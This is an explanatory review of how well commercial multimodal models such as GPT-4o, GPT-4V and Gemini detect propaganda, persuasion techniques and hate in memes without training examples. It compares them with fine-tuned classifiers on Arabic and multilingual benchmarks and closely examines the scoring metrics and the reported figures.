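# How reliably do commercial multimodal models judge propaganda and persuasion in images without training examples?

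## What is a model asked to do when it judges an image for propaganda?

Propaganda is communication that uses well-defined rhetorical and psychological devices to influence people's opinions or actions towards a specific goal. This definition goes back to the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American organization of the 1930s, and computer scientists who try to detect propaganda automatically still use versions of it. They worked first on news articles and social media posts, and more recently on images. Most of those images are memes, which are pictures with words laid over them that people copy, alter and pass on.

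To judge images for propaganda, researchers can either train a fairly small model on thousands of images that people have labelled or ask a large multimodal model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The best-known multimodal models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, are commercial. Outsiders use them through a paid interface, and the companies keep the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) private. In zero-shot classification, the model gets only a written instruction, with no labelled examples in the prompt and no training on the task.

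### How a commercial model arrives at a label

*Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (Park and Kim, 2025) describes the general design of multimodal models of this type, which couple a language model with a visual encoder. The encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, or lists of numbers. The language model processes these together with the words of the instruction and generates a reply piece by piece. The system has no component specifically for propaganda. The label is a word somewhere in the reply, and the researchers write a short program to find and record it.

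*ArMeme* (Alam, Hasnat and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the prompts used to test GPT-4 and Gemini models on Arabic memes. In it, the researchers tell the model that it is an expert in analysing social media images, and ask it to work out the context from the picture and pay close attention to the words, which optical character recognition (OCR) software has already extracted. The model must reply in JSON, a rigid format that other programs can read, with a description of at most 100 words and one of four labels: "propaganda", "not-propaganda", "not-meme" or "other". The researchers found the wording by trial and error in OpenAI's chat interface.

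That prompt does not define propaganda, whereas the people who labelled the same memes had a written definition, numbered criteria, sample pictures and several rounds of training. The label "other" also had a different meaning for them. Annotators used it for memes with explicit nudity, memes in languages other than Arabic and memes they could not make out, while the prompt describes it as the label for anything that fits none of the remaining three labels. Some of the model's "errors" in such a test may therefore come from the difference between the two sets of instructions. A zero-shot score of this kind measures how closely the model's existing understanding of a term matches the annotators' guidelines, which the model was not given.

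Prompts can include more of the criteria for judging an image. A prompt for hateful memes in *Detecting Hope, Hate, and Emotion in Arabic Textual Speech and Multi-modal Memes* (2025) lists what to flag, such as mockery of a group for its ethnicity or religion, and what not to flag, such as criticism of a government rather than a people. The model must describe the image, give its analysis and finish with either "hate" or "no hate".

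A model gives its label as ordinary text, so its response can lack a label altogether. Park and Kim left the LLaVA family of open models out of their main analysis because these models often ignored the instructions and gave unstable output. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, trained an open model to write out its reasoning, then a line beginning "Label:", then an explanation. They gave correct formatting and a correct label equal weight in the training reward, 0.35 each. A commercial model may also refuse to answer, and researchers then have to decide whether to count the refusal as a mistake.

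### How a fine-tuned model differs

A fine-tuned classifier can only return one of its labels. Its pretrained encoder converts a text or picture into a single vector *h*. A classification layer, or head, then computes one score per label, *z* = *Wh* + *b*, where *W* and *b* are learned. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the label with the highest probability is the answer. During training, the software compares these probabilities with the label people assigned and adjusts the weights to make that label more probable. It repeats this over the whole training set several times.

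For ArMeme, Alam and colleagues trained such models on 4,007 labelled memes, used another 584 to choose settings and tested them on 1,134 more. Some of the models used only the text and others only the image. For a later project on hateful memes, *AHA-Memes*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) used 3,500 memes to train classifiers that combine both. These classifiers join the vector from a text encoder to the vector from an image encoder and pass the result through a small two-layer network.

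A classifier trained on labelled examples learns things that no guideline spells out, such as how annotators tend to decide borderline cases and roughly how common each label is. However, a classifier trained to detect propaganda can't be used to detect hate until someone supplies a new set of labels, whereas a researcher can switch a zero-shot model to the new task by rewriting a sentence in the prompt.

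Whether a result counts as zero-shot or fine-tuned depends more on the training data than on the form of the output. In some experiments, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues fitted versions of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B with a classification head. In others, they trained the model to write its label as text. Both counted as fine-tuned. The result was zero-shot only when they prompted a model without any such training, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

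### Four questions that look like one

Researchers put at least four different questions to these models, and an answer to one of them says little about the others.

Whether an image is propaganda depends mainly on its purpose and how it argues, and the definitions in use differ somewhat. The definition in *ArAIEval Shared Task* (Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) includes the condition that propaganda presents only one side of an argument. The ArMeme guideline instead refers to deliberate misrepresentation and to appeals to emotion and prejudice that bypass rational thought. A truthful but one-sided election poster fits the ArAIEval wording much better than the ArMeme wording.

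A persuasion technique is a named device, such as loaded language, flag-waving or whataboutism (answering a criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy). In *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes*, Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) listed 22 techniques and labeled them in 950 memes. Twenty can occur in words or pictures, while the appeal to strong emotions and "transfer" (projecting the good or bad qualities of one thing onto another) apply only to images. A meme may use several techniques, as in one example where a hammer and sickle beside two Republican politicians counts as transfer and the word "traitors" as name calling.

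Dimitrov and colleagues declined to judge whether a meme as a whole is propaganda. They argue that the presence of a technique does not make a meme propagandistic, because that judgement would require, among other things, establishing its intent. Under the ArMeme guideline, by contrast, annotators choose "propaganda" for memes that contain propaganda techniques. Advertisements and jokes constantly exaggerate, so the ArMeme rule, taken literally, could include many memes that nobody would ordinarily call propaganda. Considering intent avoids this, but annotators and models then have to guess what an anonymous author intended. Scores on "propaganda detection" generalize from one dataset to another only to the extent that both datasets treat techniques and intent in the same way.

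Persuasiveness is a matter of degree and depends on a stated message. In the data that Park and Kim use, four people rate from 0 to 10 how persuasively an image supports a given sentence. Many of the sentences are harmless public advice, such as a request to clean up trash after fishing. A road-safety poster with a wrecked car appeals to fear and could score nine for "Wear a seat belt", yet few people would object to it as propaganda.

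*Propaganda to Hate* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) defines a hateful meme as a direct or indirect attack on people based on a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion, sex, disability or immigration status. Under the AHA-Memes guidelines, content that is rude or insulting but has no such target is labeled not hateful. Other datasets use the label "harmful", a looser category whose limits vary between projects.

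Hate and propaganda only partly overlap. For *Propaganda to Hate*, one annotator went through a test set of about 600 Arabic memes that already had propaganda labels and judged 154 of them hateful. Of the 171 propagandistic memes, 56 were hateful, about a third. By subtraction, the other 98 hateful memes made up somewhat under a quarter of the non-propagandistic ones. Hate was more common among the propagandistic memes, but a detector that used either label as a stand-in for the other would have been wrong about most of the memes it flagged.

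An invented meme illustrates the differences. It is a photograph of elderly patients lying on trolleys in a hospital corridor, with the caption "The council got a new town hall. Your grandmother got a corridor."

| Question | Form of the answer | Plausible answer for this meme |
|---|---|---|
| Is it propaganda? | Yes or no | Yes |
| Which techniques does it use? | Any number of names from a list | Appeal to strong emotions, smears, causal oversimplification |
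| How persuasive is it? | A rating from 0 to 10 for a stated message | 8 for "Vote the council out", 3 for "Give blood" |
| Is it hateful? | Yes or no | No, since a council is not a protected group |

If the first sentence of the caption were changed to "The refugees got new flats", the answer about hate would probably change from no to yes, because the meme would then set its readers against people for their immigration status. The photograph would be the same, and the list of techniques would hardly change. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues make the same point with a photograph of a smiling family, which is harmless on its own but becomes hateful under a targeted caption.

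None of the four answers shows whether the image is genuine; detecting fakes is a separate field with its own methods. The corridor might be in another country, or a program might have generated the whole scene, and the answers in the table would be the same. The ArMeme guideline lists editing as a typical feature of memes. Park and Kim analyse 562 images, half from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, and half from the web, and raters scored both halves on the same scale.

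### How researchers score the answers

Researchers score a model by comparing its labels with those that people gave. For example, the two-class test set of the ArAIEval competition holds 607 Arabic memes, 436 ordinary and 171 propagandistic, so the prevalence of propaganda (its share of all items) is 28.2%. If a model flagged 150 of these memes as propaganda and was right about 100 of them, it would have flagged 50 ordinary memes by mistake, missed 71 propagandistic ones and correctly passed 386 ordinary ones.

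Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 486 out of 607, or 80.1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that should be flagged, here 100 out of 150, or 0.67. Recall is the share of items that should be flagged that the model does flag, here 100 out of 171, or 0.58. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 0.62 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model gains little by flagging every item.

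The same calculation gives the imaginary model an F1 of 0.86 for the class "not propaganda". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, 0.74, so the 171 propagandistic memes together count as much as the 436 ordinary ones.

The majority baseline gives a point of comparison. It is the score a model would get by ignoring its input and always giving the most common label, here "not propaganda".

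| Answers | Accuracy | Recall for propaganda | F1, propaganda | F1, not propaganda | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model | 80.1% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Always "not propaganda" | 71.8% | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Always "propaganda" | 28.2% | 1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.22 |

A program that always answers "not propaganda" is right 71.8% of the time. Its accuracy is only about eight points below the imaginary model's, but its macro-F1 is far lower, at 0.42 against 0.74. For this reason Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues compare models mainly by macro-F1, and *MIND* (2025), a paper on harmful memes, also ranks it above accuracy when the classes are uneven. Alam and colleagues instead chose their trained ArMeme models by weighted F1, which averages the classes in proportion to their size. Weighted F1 falls less when a model neglects the rare class, so the program that always answers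 "not propaganda" would score 0.60.

Macro-F1 can also mislead when tasks have different numbers of labels. The majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer, scores lower as the number of labels rises, because each label it never uses adds a zero to the average. In the four-label version of ArMeme, this baseline has an accuracy of 65.8%, not far below the two-class figure, but a macro-F1 of 0.20. A macro-F1 of 0.35 would therefore be clearly above the baseline with four labels, but a poor result with two.

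Random guessing can be harder to beat on macro-F1 than always choosing the majority class. On the AHA-Memes test set, always answering "not hateful" gives an accuracy of 66.3%, a macro-F1 of 0.399 and a recall of zero for hate. Random guessing lowers the accuracy to 55.3% but raises the macro-F1 to 0.50. A macro-F1 below about 0.5 on a two-class test is therefore no evidence of skill, even when the accuracy looks respectable.

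Scores for persuasion techniques are much lower, partly because the task is harder and partly because of how the scores are calculated. A system makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each of some 20 techniques, and the macro average counts them all equally, though many are rare. Even competitive trained systems do badly at marking the exact words that contain a technique. The system in *MemeMind at ArAIEval Shared Task* (2024), which came third in a contest on Arabic text, had a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 0.32.

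### From CLIP to instruction-following models

The zero-shot approach failed when researchers first tried it on persuasion techniques in memes. In *LIIR at SemEval-2021 task 6*, Ghadery, Sileo and Moens (2021) used CLIP, an OpenAI model with separate encoders for pictures and text, trained to give matching pairs a high score. For each technique, they wrote a sentence stating that the image commits that fallacy, and CLIP scored how well the sentence fitted the meme. The results seemed no better than chance. The researchers suggested that the task might be too abstract for CLIP without training. Yet a classifier that they trained on CLIP's features with 687 labelled memes reached a macro-F1 of 0.22, against 0.05 for the majority baseline. The features evidently held some usable information about the techniques that matching pictures to the names of fallacies did not extract. CLIP also could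 not follow instructions or work through what a caption implies. Language models that could do so were first used on text, and *Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection* (2023) tested versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 on written propaganda. Once OpenAI and Google offered models that accept pictures along with instructions, researchers could use the same method on memes. The ArMeme experiments of 2024 tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini on Arabic memes, and a year later *MIND* included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash among the baselines for a new zero-shot method.

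## How accurately do commercial models detect propaganda in memes?

In the 2024 ArMeme study by Alam and colleagues, the best commercial model labelled about 85% of a set of Arabic memes correctly when asked a yes-or-no question, and found about two thirds of the propagandistic ones. When the commercial models had to choose from four labels, they were about as accurate as a program that always gives the most common answer, or worse. Much of the gap between these results comes from how the tests work.

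### Four labels: the ArMeme test

Alam and colleagues collected 129,498 images, 107,307 of them from Instagram and the rest from Facebook, Pinterest and Twitter. They used software to remove near-duplicates, images in which OCR found no text, and images that an in-house classifier flagged as non-memes. They then randomly selected about 6,000 of the remaining images because they could not afford to label more. Three native Arabic speakers labelled each image, and the team used the majority label. They dropped about 200 memes on which the annotators disagreed, which left 5,725.

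| Label | All images | Share | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not propaganda | 3,764 | 65.7% | 746 |
| Propaganda | 1,388 | 24.2% | 275 |
| Not-meme | 286 | 5.0% | 57 |
| Other | 287 | 5.0% | 56 |

In this set, 33% of the memes from Facebook contain propaganda, compared with 23% of those from Instagram and 22% of those from Pinterest.

The researchers gave three commercial models, GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 Turbo that accepts images), GPT-4o and Gemini, both the picture and the OCR text. The description of the experiments lists the Gemini model as Gemini Pro, but the note under the results lists it as a preview of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. The prompt, described earlier, introduces the model as a specialist in identifying propaganda in Arabic contexts, and its sample reply already has "propaganda" filled in as the label. Either detail could make a model more likely to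 answer "propaganda".

For comparison, the team trained a range of smaller models. The model that used both picture and text combined features from AraBERT, an Arabic language model, and ConvNeXt, an image network, and passed them to a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. Qarib, another Arabic language model, scored highest of all the models after the team fine-tuned it on the text alone. The team trained each language model ten times with different random starting points and kept the version that did best on the development set. They ran the multimodal commercial models with default settings.

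| Model | Input | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, zero-shot | Image and text | 68.1% | 0.619 | 0.340 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | Image and text | 65.3% | 0.639 | 0.363 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, zero-shot | Image and text | 51.9% | 0.521 | 0.276 |
| AraBERT + ConvNeXt, trained | Image and text | 68.3% | 0.659 | 0.513 |
| Qarib, fine-tuned | Text | 69.7% | 0.690 | 0.551 |
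| Always "not propaganda" | None | 65.8% | 0.522 | 0.198 |
| Random guessing | None | 47.9% | 0.479 | 0.239 |

The GPT models and the trained models are about equally accurate. GPT-4V and the trained classifier with the same input differ by 0.2 percentage points, or two or three memes out of 1,134. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* memes is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 1.4 points here, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. Differences of two or three points between models could therefore easily be due to chance.

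Gemini did much worse. Its accuracy was 14 points below the majority baseline, a program that always answers "not propaganda". GPT-4o's accuracy was also slightly below this baseline, so Alam and colleagues' statement that all models outperform the majority and random baselines is wrong for accuracy. It is correct for the macro-F1 scores in the table, although GPT-4V given only the image scored 0.223, slightly below random guessing. The two trained models in the table scored 0.51 and 0.55, far ahead of the three commercial models, which scored 0.36 at best.

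### How two small labels decide the macro-F1

The labels "not-meme" and "other" cover only 113 of the 1,134 test images but determine half of the macro-F1, because every label has equal weight. A model that judged every propagandistic and every ordinary meme correctly but never used these two labels would have an accuracy of 90% but a macro-F1 of at most 0.48, lower than either trained model in the table. A more typical model, with an F1 of 0.80 for "not propaganda", 0.55 for "propaganda" and zero for the other two, would score 0.34, the same as GPT-4V.

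A zero-shot model had little chance of using the small labels as the annotators did. The annotators first decided whether the image was a meme, which required humorous text over a picture. Book covers that might have come from an advertisement failed this test. Next they checked whether the meme belonged under "other". Besides the cases mentioned earlier, that label covered memes that rely on numbers or figures for their meaning and memes with explicitly offensive words. The annotators labelled one published example, a joke built on a television scene, "other" only because its dialogue was in English. They considered propaganda only after both checks.

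The prompt reduces all this to a single choice, with one sentence on "other" and no explanation of "not-meme". It also begins by telling the model that the images are Arabic memes, which, taken literally, rules out the answer "not-meme". The images make this worse because all of them had passed the automatic filter for memes, so those that people later labelled "not-meme" are mostly ones that software would mistake for memes.

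A zero-shot model can badly misapply this kind of label. When Kmainasi and colleagues did not ask Llama-3.2-11B, an open model, to reason step by step, it labeled about 95% of the same test images "not-meme" and its accuracy was 7%.

A trained model, by contrast, had 199 examples of "not-meme" and 202 of "other", so it could learn, for instance, that text in Latin letters usually means "other". It may also have had a cue unrelated to the memes' content. After the labelling, an annotator corrected OCR errors in the text, but only for memes in the two large classes. If the experiments used the corrected text, garbled Arabic would have indicated one of the small classes.

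Based on the published averages, the trained classifier with combined input must have had a lower F1 than GPT-4o on at least one of the two large labels, "propaganda" and "not propaganda". Its macro-F1 is 0.150 higher than GPT-4o's, so its four F1 scores add up to 0.600 more. If that entire gain came from the two small labels, each of which covers about 5% of the test set, its weighted F1 would be about 0.030 higher. If any of the gain came from a large label, the difference would be greater still. The actual difference is 0.020.

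The same calculation is only slightly more favourable to Qarib. If Qarib was at least as good as GPT-4o on both large labels, more than nine tenths of its lead in macro-F1 came from the small labels. The large gap in macro-F1 therefore mainly reflects how well each model picked out non-memes and oddities, and is weak evidence about which model is better at recognising propaganda.

Some figures in the ArMeme results are also inconsistent with each other. Weighted recall should equal accuracy, because multiplying each class's recall by its share of the test set and adding the results gives the fraction of all memes labelled correctly. For GPT-4V with combined input, however, weighted recall is 0.330 and accuracy is 0.681, and for GPT-4o they are 0.354 and 0.653. The weighted precision in these two rows, 0.461 and 0.443, also looks too low. For the other models, weighted recall and accuracy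 match, apart from one rounding difference.

All four numbers would make sense as macro averages, so they are probably in the wrong columns. If so, they confirm the weakness on the small classes. A macro recall of 0.354 and an accuracy of 0.653 mean that GPT-4o's recall on the two small classes averaged at most about 23%.

### Two labels: the ArAIEval test

In another experiment, Alam and colleagues used memes from the ArAIEval competition, which come from the same collection but have only the two main labels. The test set, used as an example earlier, has 436 ordinary memes and 171 propagandistic ones. This time the commercial models received only the image, which still included the meme's words.

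For the competition, Hasanain and colleagues gave teams 2,143 labelled memes for training and 312 for development. Teams could enter a system for the text alone, the image alone or both.

| System | Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | Image | 0.810 |
| GPT-4V, zero-shot | Image | 0.645 |
| Best competition entry | Image and text | 0.805 |
| Best competition entry | Text | 0.787 |
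| Best competition entry | Image | 0.711 |
| Competition baseline (random) | Image and text | 0.493 |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.2% and GPT-4V's was 76.4%. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many propagandistic memes each model missed. Alam and colleagues don't report those counts, but their reported averages are precise enough to calculate them.

GPT-4o's accuracy of 85.17% on 607 memes means it classified 517 correctly and 90 incorrectly. If *h* is the number of propagandistic memes it flagged and *f* is the number of the 436 ordinary memes it flagged by mistake, then *h* + (436 − *f*) = 517, so *h* = *f* + 81. Setting *f* = 35 reproduces the published weighted precision (84.80%) and weighted F1 (84.87%) to within 0.01 points, and neighbouring values fit less well. The macro-F1 is then 0.810.

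| | GPT-4o: "propaganda" | GPT-4o: "not propaganda" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: propaganda | 116 | 55 | 171 |
| Annotators: not propaganda | 35 | 401 | 436 |

GPT-4o detected 68% of the propaganda memes (recall) and wrongly flagged 8% of the ordinary ones. Of the memes it flagged, 77% were propaganda (precision). The recall estimate has a 95% margin of error of about seven points because the test included only 171 propaganda memes.

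The same method gives about 56 hits, 115 misses, 28 false alarms and 408 correct rejections for GPT-4V. The newer model found twice as many of the propagandistic memes (116 against 56) with seven more false alarms. That is a very large change between two models that OpenAI released within about a year of each other, and the nine-point difference in accuracy doesn't show most of it.

#### A tie with the best trained system

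GPT-4o scored 0.810 and the best competition entry scored 0.805, a difference so small that the two are best treated as tied. Two more missed memes would have erased GPT-4o's lead. The 95% margin of error on its accuracy is about three points either way, and the margin on its macro-F1 is probably somewhat wider, because half of that score depends on the smaller class.

The winning team, AlexUNLP-MZ, combined BLOOMZ-1b1, a multilingual language model with about a billion parameters, with ResNet101, an image network. They used a weighted loss, a standard way to handle uneven classes, and a contrastive loss, which trains a model to give similar internal representations to examples with the same label. They also used a large language model to extract features from the memes. Three other teams scored 0.797 or 0.798 on combined input, so 0.80 seems to have been about the limit for these methods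 with some 2,000 training memes.

The difference from the best image-only entry is 0.099, too large to be explained by chance. However, only three teams entered that part of the contest, and their systems relied on image networks that are much less able than GPT-4o to read Arabic text in a picture.

Alam and colleagues conclude that "fine-tuned models significantly outperform LLMs". Their four-label results support this on macro-F1, but the conclusion fails on the two-label test, for which they neither trained models nor compared results with the competition scores. On that test, a model given neither training examples nor the separately extracted text did as well as the best system trained on 2,143 examples. This result deserves more weight from a researcher who only wants to know whether a meme is propaganda, because the test contains only memes labelled as propaganda or not, though it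 comes from a single run of one model on one set of memes.

#### The result for Gemini

For Gemini Pro 1.0, Alam and colleagues report an accuracy of 72.5%, a weighted F1 of 0.663 and a macro-F1 of 0.345. The last figure is lower than the 0.42 for always answering "not propaganda", and it cannot be an average over two classes. Call the F1 for ordinary memes *a* and the F1 for propagandistic memes *b*. The reported averages would require

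(*a* + *b*)/2 = 0.345 and 0.718*a* + 0.282*b* = 0.663.

The solution is *a* = 1.07, but an F1 score can't exceed 1.

A third label probably explains this. Standard scoring software averages F1 over every label that appears in either the annotations or the model's answers. Gemini may sometimes have refused or given a reply that the researchers' program could not read. If the program recorded these cases as a separate label, that label would have an F1 of zero and the software would divide by three instead of two. The sum of *a* and *b* would then be 1.035 instead of 0.69, which gives *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.18, and the average over the two real classes would be about 0.52.

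Gemini's reported accuracy is another sign that some memes had no usable answer. The paper gives it as 72.47%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 607 produces that figure (439 would be 72.32% and 440 would be 72.49%). Gemini may have been scored on fewer memes than the GPT models, or the figure may be a misprint.

The corrected macro-F1 is still poor, and Gemini came close to always answering "not propaganda". Its F1 of 0.18 for propaganda means that it found between 10% and 14% of the propagandistic memes, unless its precision was worse than random flagging would achieve.

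#### Where the two experiments disagree

The small labels do not explain the whole difference between GPT-4o's results. Alam and colleagues also ran the four-label test with the image alone, and GPT-4o had a weighted F1 of 0.634 and a macro-F1 of 0.305. If the macro-F1 averages all four labels, these scores imply an F1 for propaganda of at most 0.41, compared with 0.72 in the two-label test.

The 113 extra images in the four-label test cannot fully explain GPT-4o's lower score. If the model had wrongly called all of them propaganda and otherwise performed as it did in the two-label test, its F1 would have fallen from 0.810 to about 0.59, not to 0.305. A two-label test needs a different instruction, and the new wording may have suited the model better. In the four-label test, GPT-4o may also have put some propagandistic memes under "other". The same model with the same type of input detected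 propaganda poorly in one experiment and fairly well in another in the same paper, so it would be unwise to quote either score without the other.

### Four languages: the SemEval-2024 contest

SemEval is a yearly series of contests in language processing. One 2024 task asked teams to decide whether memes in English, Arabic, Bulgarian and Macedonian were propagandistic. The organisers counted a meme as propagandistic if it contained at least one of 22 persuasion techniques. They supplied 1,650 labelled examples, all in English, so every team had no training data in the other three languages.

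In *BERTastic at SemEval-2024 Task 4*, Mahmoud and Nakov (2024) entered GPT-4V in the competition without any training. The model received the meme, its text and the names of the 22 techniques. It had to return a description, a list of the techniques present and a true-or-false judgement of whether the meme was propagandistic. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.667 over the four languages, the highest average of any team. Mahmoud and Nakov computed this average themselves, and the organisers ranked each language separately.

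| | English | Arabic | Bulgarian | Macedonian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memes in the test set | 600 | 160 | 100 | 100 | |
| GPT-4V, zero-shot | 0.716 | 0.603 | 0.662 | 0.686 | 0.667 |
| BCAmirs (second on average) | 0.803 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.561 | 0.657 |
| Best score in the language | 0.810 | 0.615 | 0.671 | 0.686 | |
| Always "propagandistic" | 0.400 | 0.414 | 0.444 | 0.474 | 0.433 |

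GPT-4V came twelfth in English, where the other teams could train on labelled memes, and scored more than nine points below the winner. It came third in Arabic and Bulgarian and first in Macedonian. Many of the trained systems scored far lower outside English. One team's score fell from 0.810 in English to 0.177 in Macedonian. GPT-4V averaged 0.650 over the three languages without training data, and the next best team averaged about 0.61. The results therefore favour the zero-shot model only in languages without labelled memes.

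The test sets, however, were small and unbalanced. The published baseline scores are exactly what a program would get by always answering "non-propagandistic" if that label covered 33% of the English memes, 29% of the Arabic, 20% of the Bulgarian and 10% of the Macedonian. The last row of the table uses the same proportions to show the scores for always answering "propagandistic". Half of the Macedonian score therefore depends on about ten memes, and classifying one more or one fewer of them correctly can change the score by around four points. GPT-4V came first in Macedonian by 2.6 points, a lead that could come from a single meme, and its one-point lead in the overall average is no more reliable.

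These proportions are also the reverse of those in the Arabic collection, where roughly a quarter of the memes are propaganda. When 90% of memes are propaganda, high precision for that label is easy to achieve, and it is harder to recognise the few memes that are not. Even so, GPT-4V's macro-F1 on Arabic memes is similar in the two contests, at 0.603 for SemEval with combined input and 0.645 for ArAIEval with the image alone. Somewhat above 0.6 seems a fair estimate of that model's score on a two-label Arabic test.

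The SemEval prompt did not mention the organisers' rule that a single technique made a meme propagandistic. It told GPT-4V to list only techniques that were "100% without a doubt present" and then asked for the verdict separately. The model could therefore name a technique and still answer "false", which would count as an error if the annotators had found the same technique. *UkrMeme* (2026), which deals with Ukrainian memes, avoids this contradiction by asking the model to list the techniques or answer "NO_PROPAGANDA" if it finds none.

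On the development set, GPT-4V scored 0.751, while a support vector machine that Mahmoud and Nakov trained on CLIP features scored 0.719. GPT-4V's lead depended on the quality of the trained system, since eleven other teams placed higher on the English leaderboard with systems they built from the same English data.

#### An open model in the same contest

Grimshaw, Bontcheva and Song (2024), in *SheffieldVeraAI at SemEval-2024 Task 4*, entered LLaVA-1.5, an open, English-only model with 13 billion parameters. For memes in other languages, they machine-translated the text into English and gave the model the translation with the original picture. They did no training for the version they submitted, but the prompt included the text of one propagandistic meme as an example, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

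LLaVA scored 0.64 in English, 0.61 in Arabic, 0.54 in Bulgarian and 0.46 in Macedonian. In Arabic it ranked second, just ahead of GPT-4V, though the difference is negligible with 160 memes. This result suggests that GPT-4V benefited little from being able to read Arabic directly. In Macedonian, LLaVA scored slightly lower than a program that always answers "propagandistic" would have.

The team reached these scores only after improving the prompt on English development memes:

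| Prompt | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Image and a question about "propagandistic or persuasive techniques" | 0.42 |
| The same, with the text of the meme | 0.45 |
| Question about "persuasive" techniques only | 0.50 |
| Question about "propaganda" techniques only | 0.60 |
| The same, with five techniques named | 0.65 |
| The same, with one example in words | 0.66 |

Grimshaw and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on 1,200 English memes with eight different settings, but the best version scored 0.65, against 0.69 for the untrained model. The untrained model's score is 0.66 in one set of results and 0.69 in the other. Other teams reached 0.81 in the English test after training on the same memes, so the problem is probably this particular set-up and not the data.

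LLaVA passed propagandistic memes as harmless at a higher rate than it flagged harmless ones as propaganda. Grimshaw and colleagues asked it to explain one error of each kind. It had passed a meme about Vladimir Putin's relationship with the G20, which it described as a simple picture of two men shaking hands. Understanding the meme requires knowing who the men are and their history with each other. It had also flagged a joke about a politician standing behind a placard that read "Expand the Court", mistaking the background slogan for the meme's message. GPT-4V and GPT-4o contain far more information about public figures than a model of LLaVA's size, but their published average scores do not show how often they make the same two mistakes.

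### Newer commercial models

All the commercial scores from 2024 come from models that their makers have since replaced several times, so they don't show how current models perform. Kmainasi and colleagues ran the four-label ArMeme test on GPT-4.1 in 2026, and it reached an accuracy of 69.7% and a macro-F1 of 0.350, similar to the GPT models of 2024. GPT-4.1 may still be better at recognising propaganda, because half of the macro-F1 depends on the labels "not-meme" and "other", and a model could improve a good deal on the two main labels without the macro-F1 rising above 0.48. Testing a newer model on the 607 ArAIEval memes would give a clearer answer, because its results could be compared with GPT-4o's 116 hits and 35 false alarms.

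## Do the models rely on the picture, the words or both?

Given only the image, GPT-4o did as well as the best of the trained systems on the 607 ArAIEval memes. But it may have judged many of them by their words, since these are part of the image and GPT-4o can read them. Several experiments have varied the models' inputs, but the names of those inputs can be misleading.

### The three-way comparison on ArMeme

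Alam and colleagues ran the four-label ArMeme test on both GPT models using only the text that OCR software extracted from each meme, only the image, or both.

| Model | Input | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text | 57.3% | 0.579 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4o | Image | 69.3% | 0.634 | 0.305 |
| GPT-4o | Both | 65.3% | 0.639 | 0.363 |
| GPT-4V | Text | 66.4% | 0.624 | 0.384 |
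| GPT-4V | Image | 56.5% | 0.545 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4V | Both | 68.1% | 0.619 | 0.340 |

GPT-4o had its highest accuracy but its lowest macro-F1 (the average F1 over the four labels) when given the image alone. Its macro-F1 was highest with the image and extracted text together. The low macro-F1 and an accuracy only 3.5 points above the majority baseline suggest that GPT-4o answered "not propaganda" for most of the memes. Adding the text probably moved some answers to the rarer labels, which lowered accuracy but raised macro-F1.

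We cannot tell from the averages whether adding the text helped GPT-4o recognise propaganda. From the image alone, its F1 for propaganda was at most 0.41. With both inputs, it was at least 0.41 if the model's F1 on the two small labels, "not-meme" and "other", averaged 0.12 or less. If that average was higher, its F1 for propaganda may have fallen when the text was added.

The order is different for GPT-4V. Its accuracy was highest with both inputs, its macro-F1 and weighted F1 were highest with the text alone, and its scores on every measure were lowest with the image alone. Adding the extracted text to the image raised GPT-4V's accuracy by 11.6 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 4. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4V needed the transcription because it could not read much of the Arabic in the images, while GPT-4o could read it well enough.

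With 1,134 test memes, differences of 11 or 12 points are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o's 4-point drop is about twice its standard error even if the errors in the two runs were unrelated, so it is probably real. The 1.7-point difference between GPT-4V's text-only and combined accuracy could easily be due to chance. The text-only and combined runs may also have used different settings. Alam and colleagues describe text experiments at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, and multimodal experiments at default settings. The text-only scores could come from either set-up.

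### What "image-only" input contains

A commercial multimodal model given "image-only" input still receives the words in the picture. Alam and colleagues designed their prompt to make the models analyse any text they could read there. An image network such as ResNet, originally trained to recognise objects in photographs, can learn that a picture contains a block of Arabic script but largely cannot learn what the script means. "Image-only" results for the two kinds of model therefore rest on different information.

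| Name of the input | What a commercial multimodal model receives | What a small fine-tuned model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Extracted words | Extracted words |
| Image-only | Picture and readable words | Picture, with the words as shapes |
| Combined | Picture, readable words and a second copy of the words | Picture and extracted words |

Alam and colleagues write that the fine-tuned network ResNet50 beat GPT-4o on images, with a weighted F1 of 0.673. But their results table gives 0.637 for ResNet50 and 0.634 for GPT-4o, which is a tie. GPT-4o was 3.3 points ahead on accuracy, and ResNet50 was 0.129 ahead on macro-F1. The comparison cannot show which model understands pictures better, because GPT-4o could use the words and ResNet50 mostly could not.

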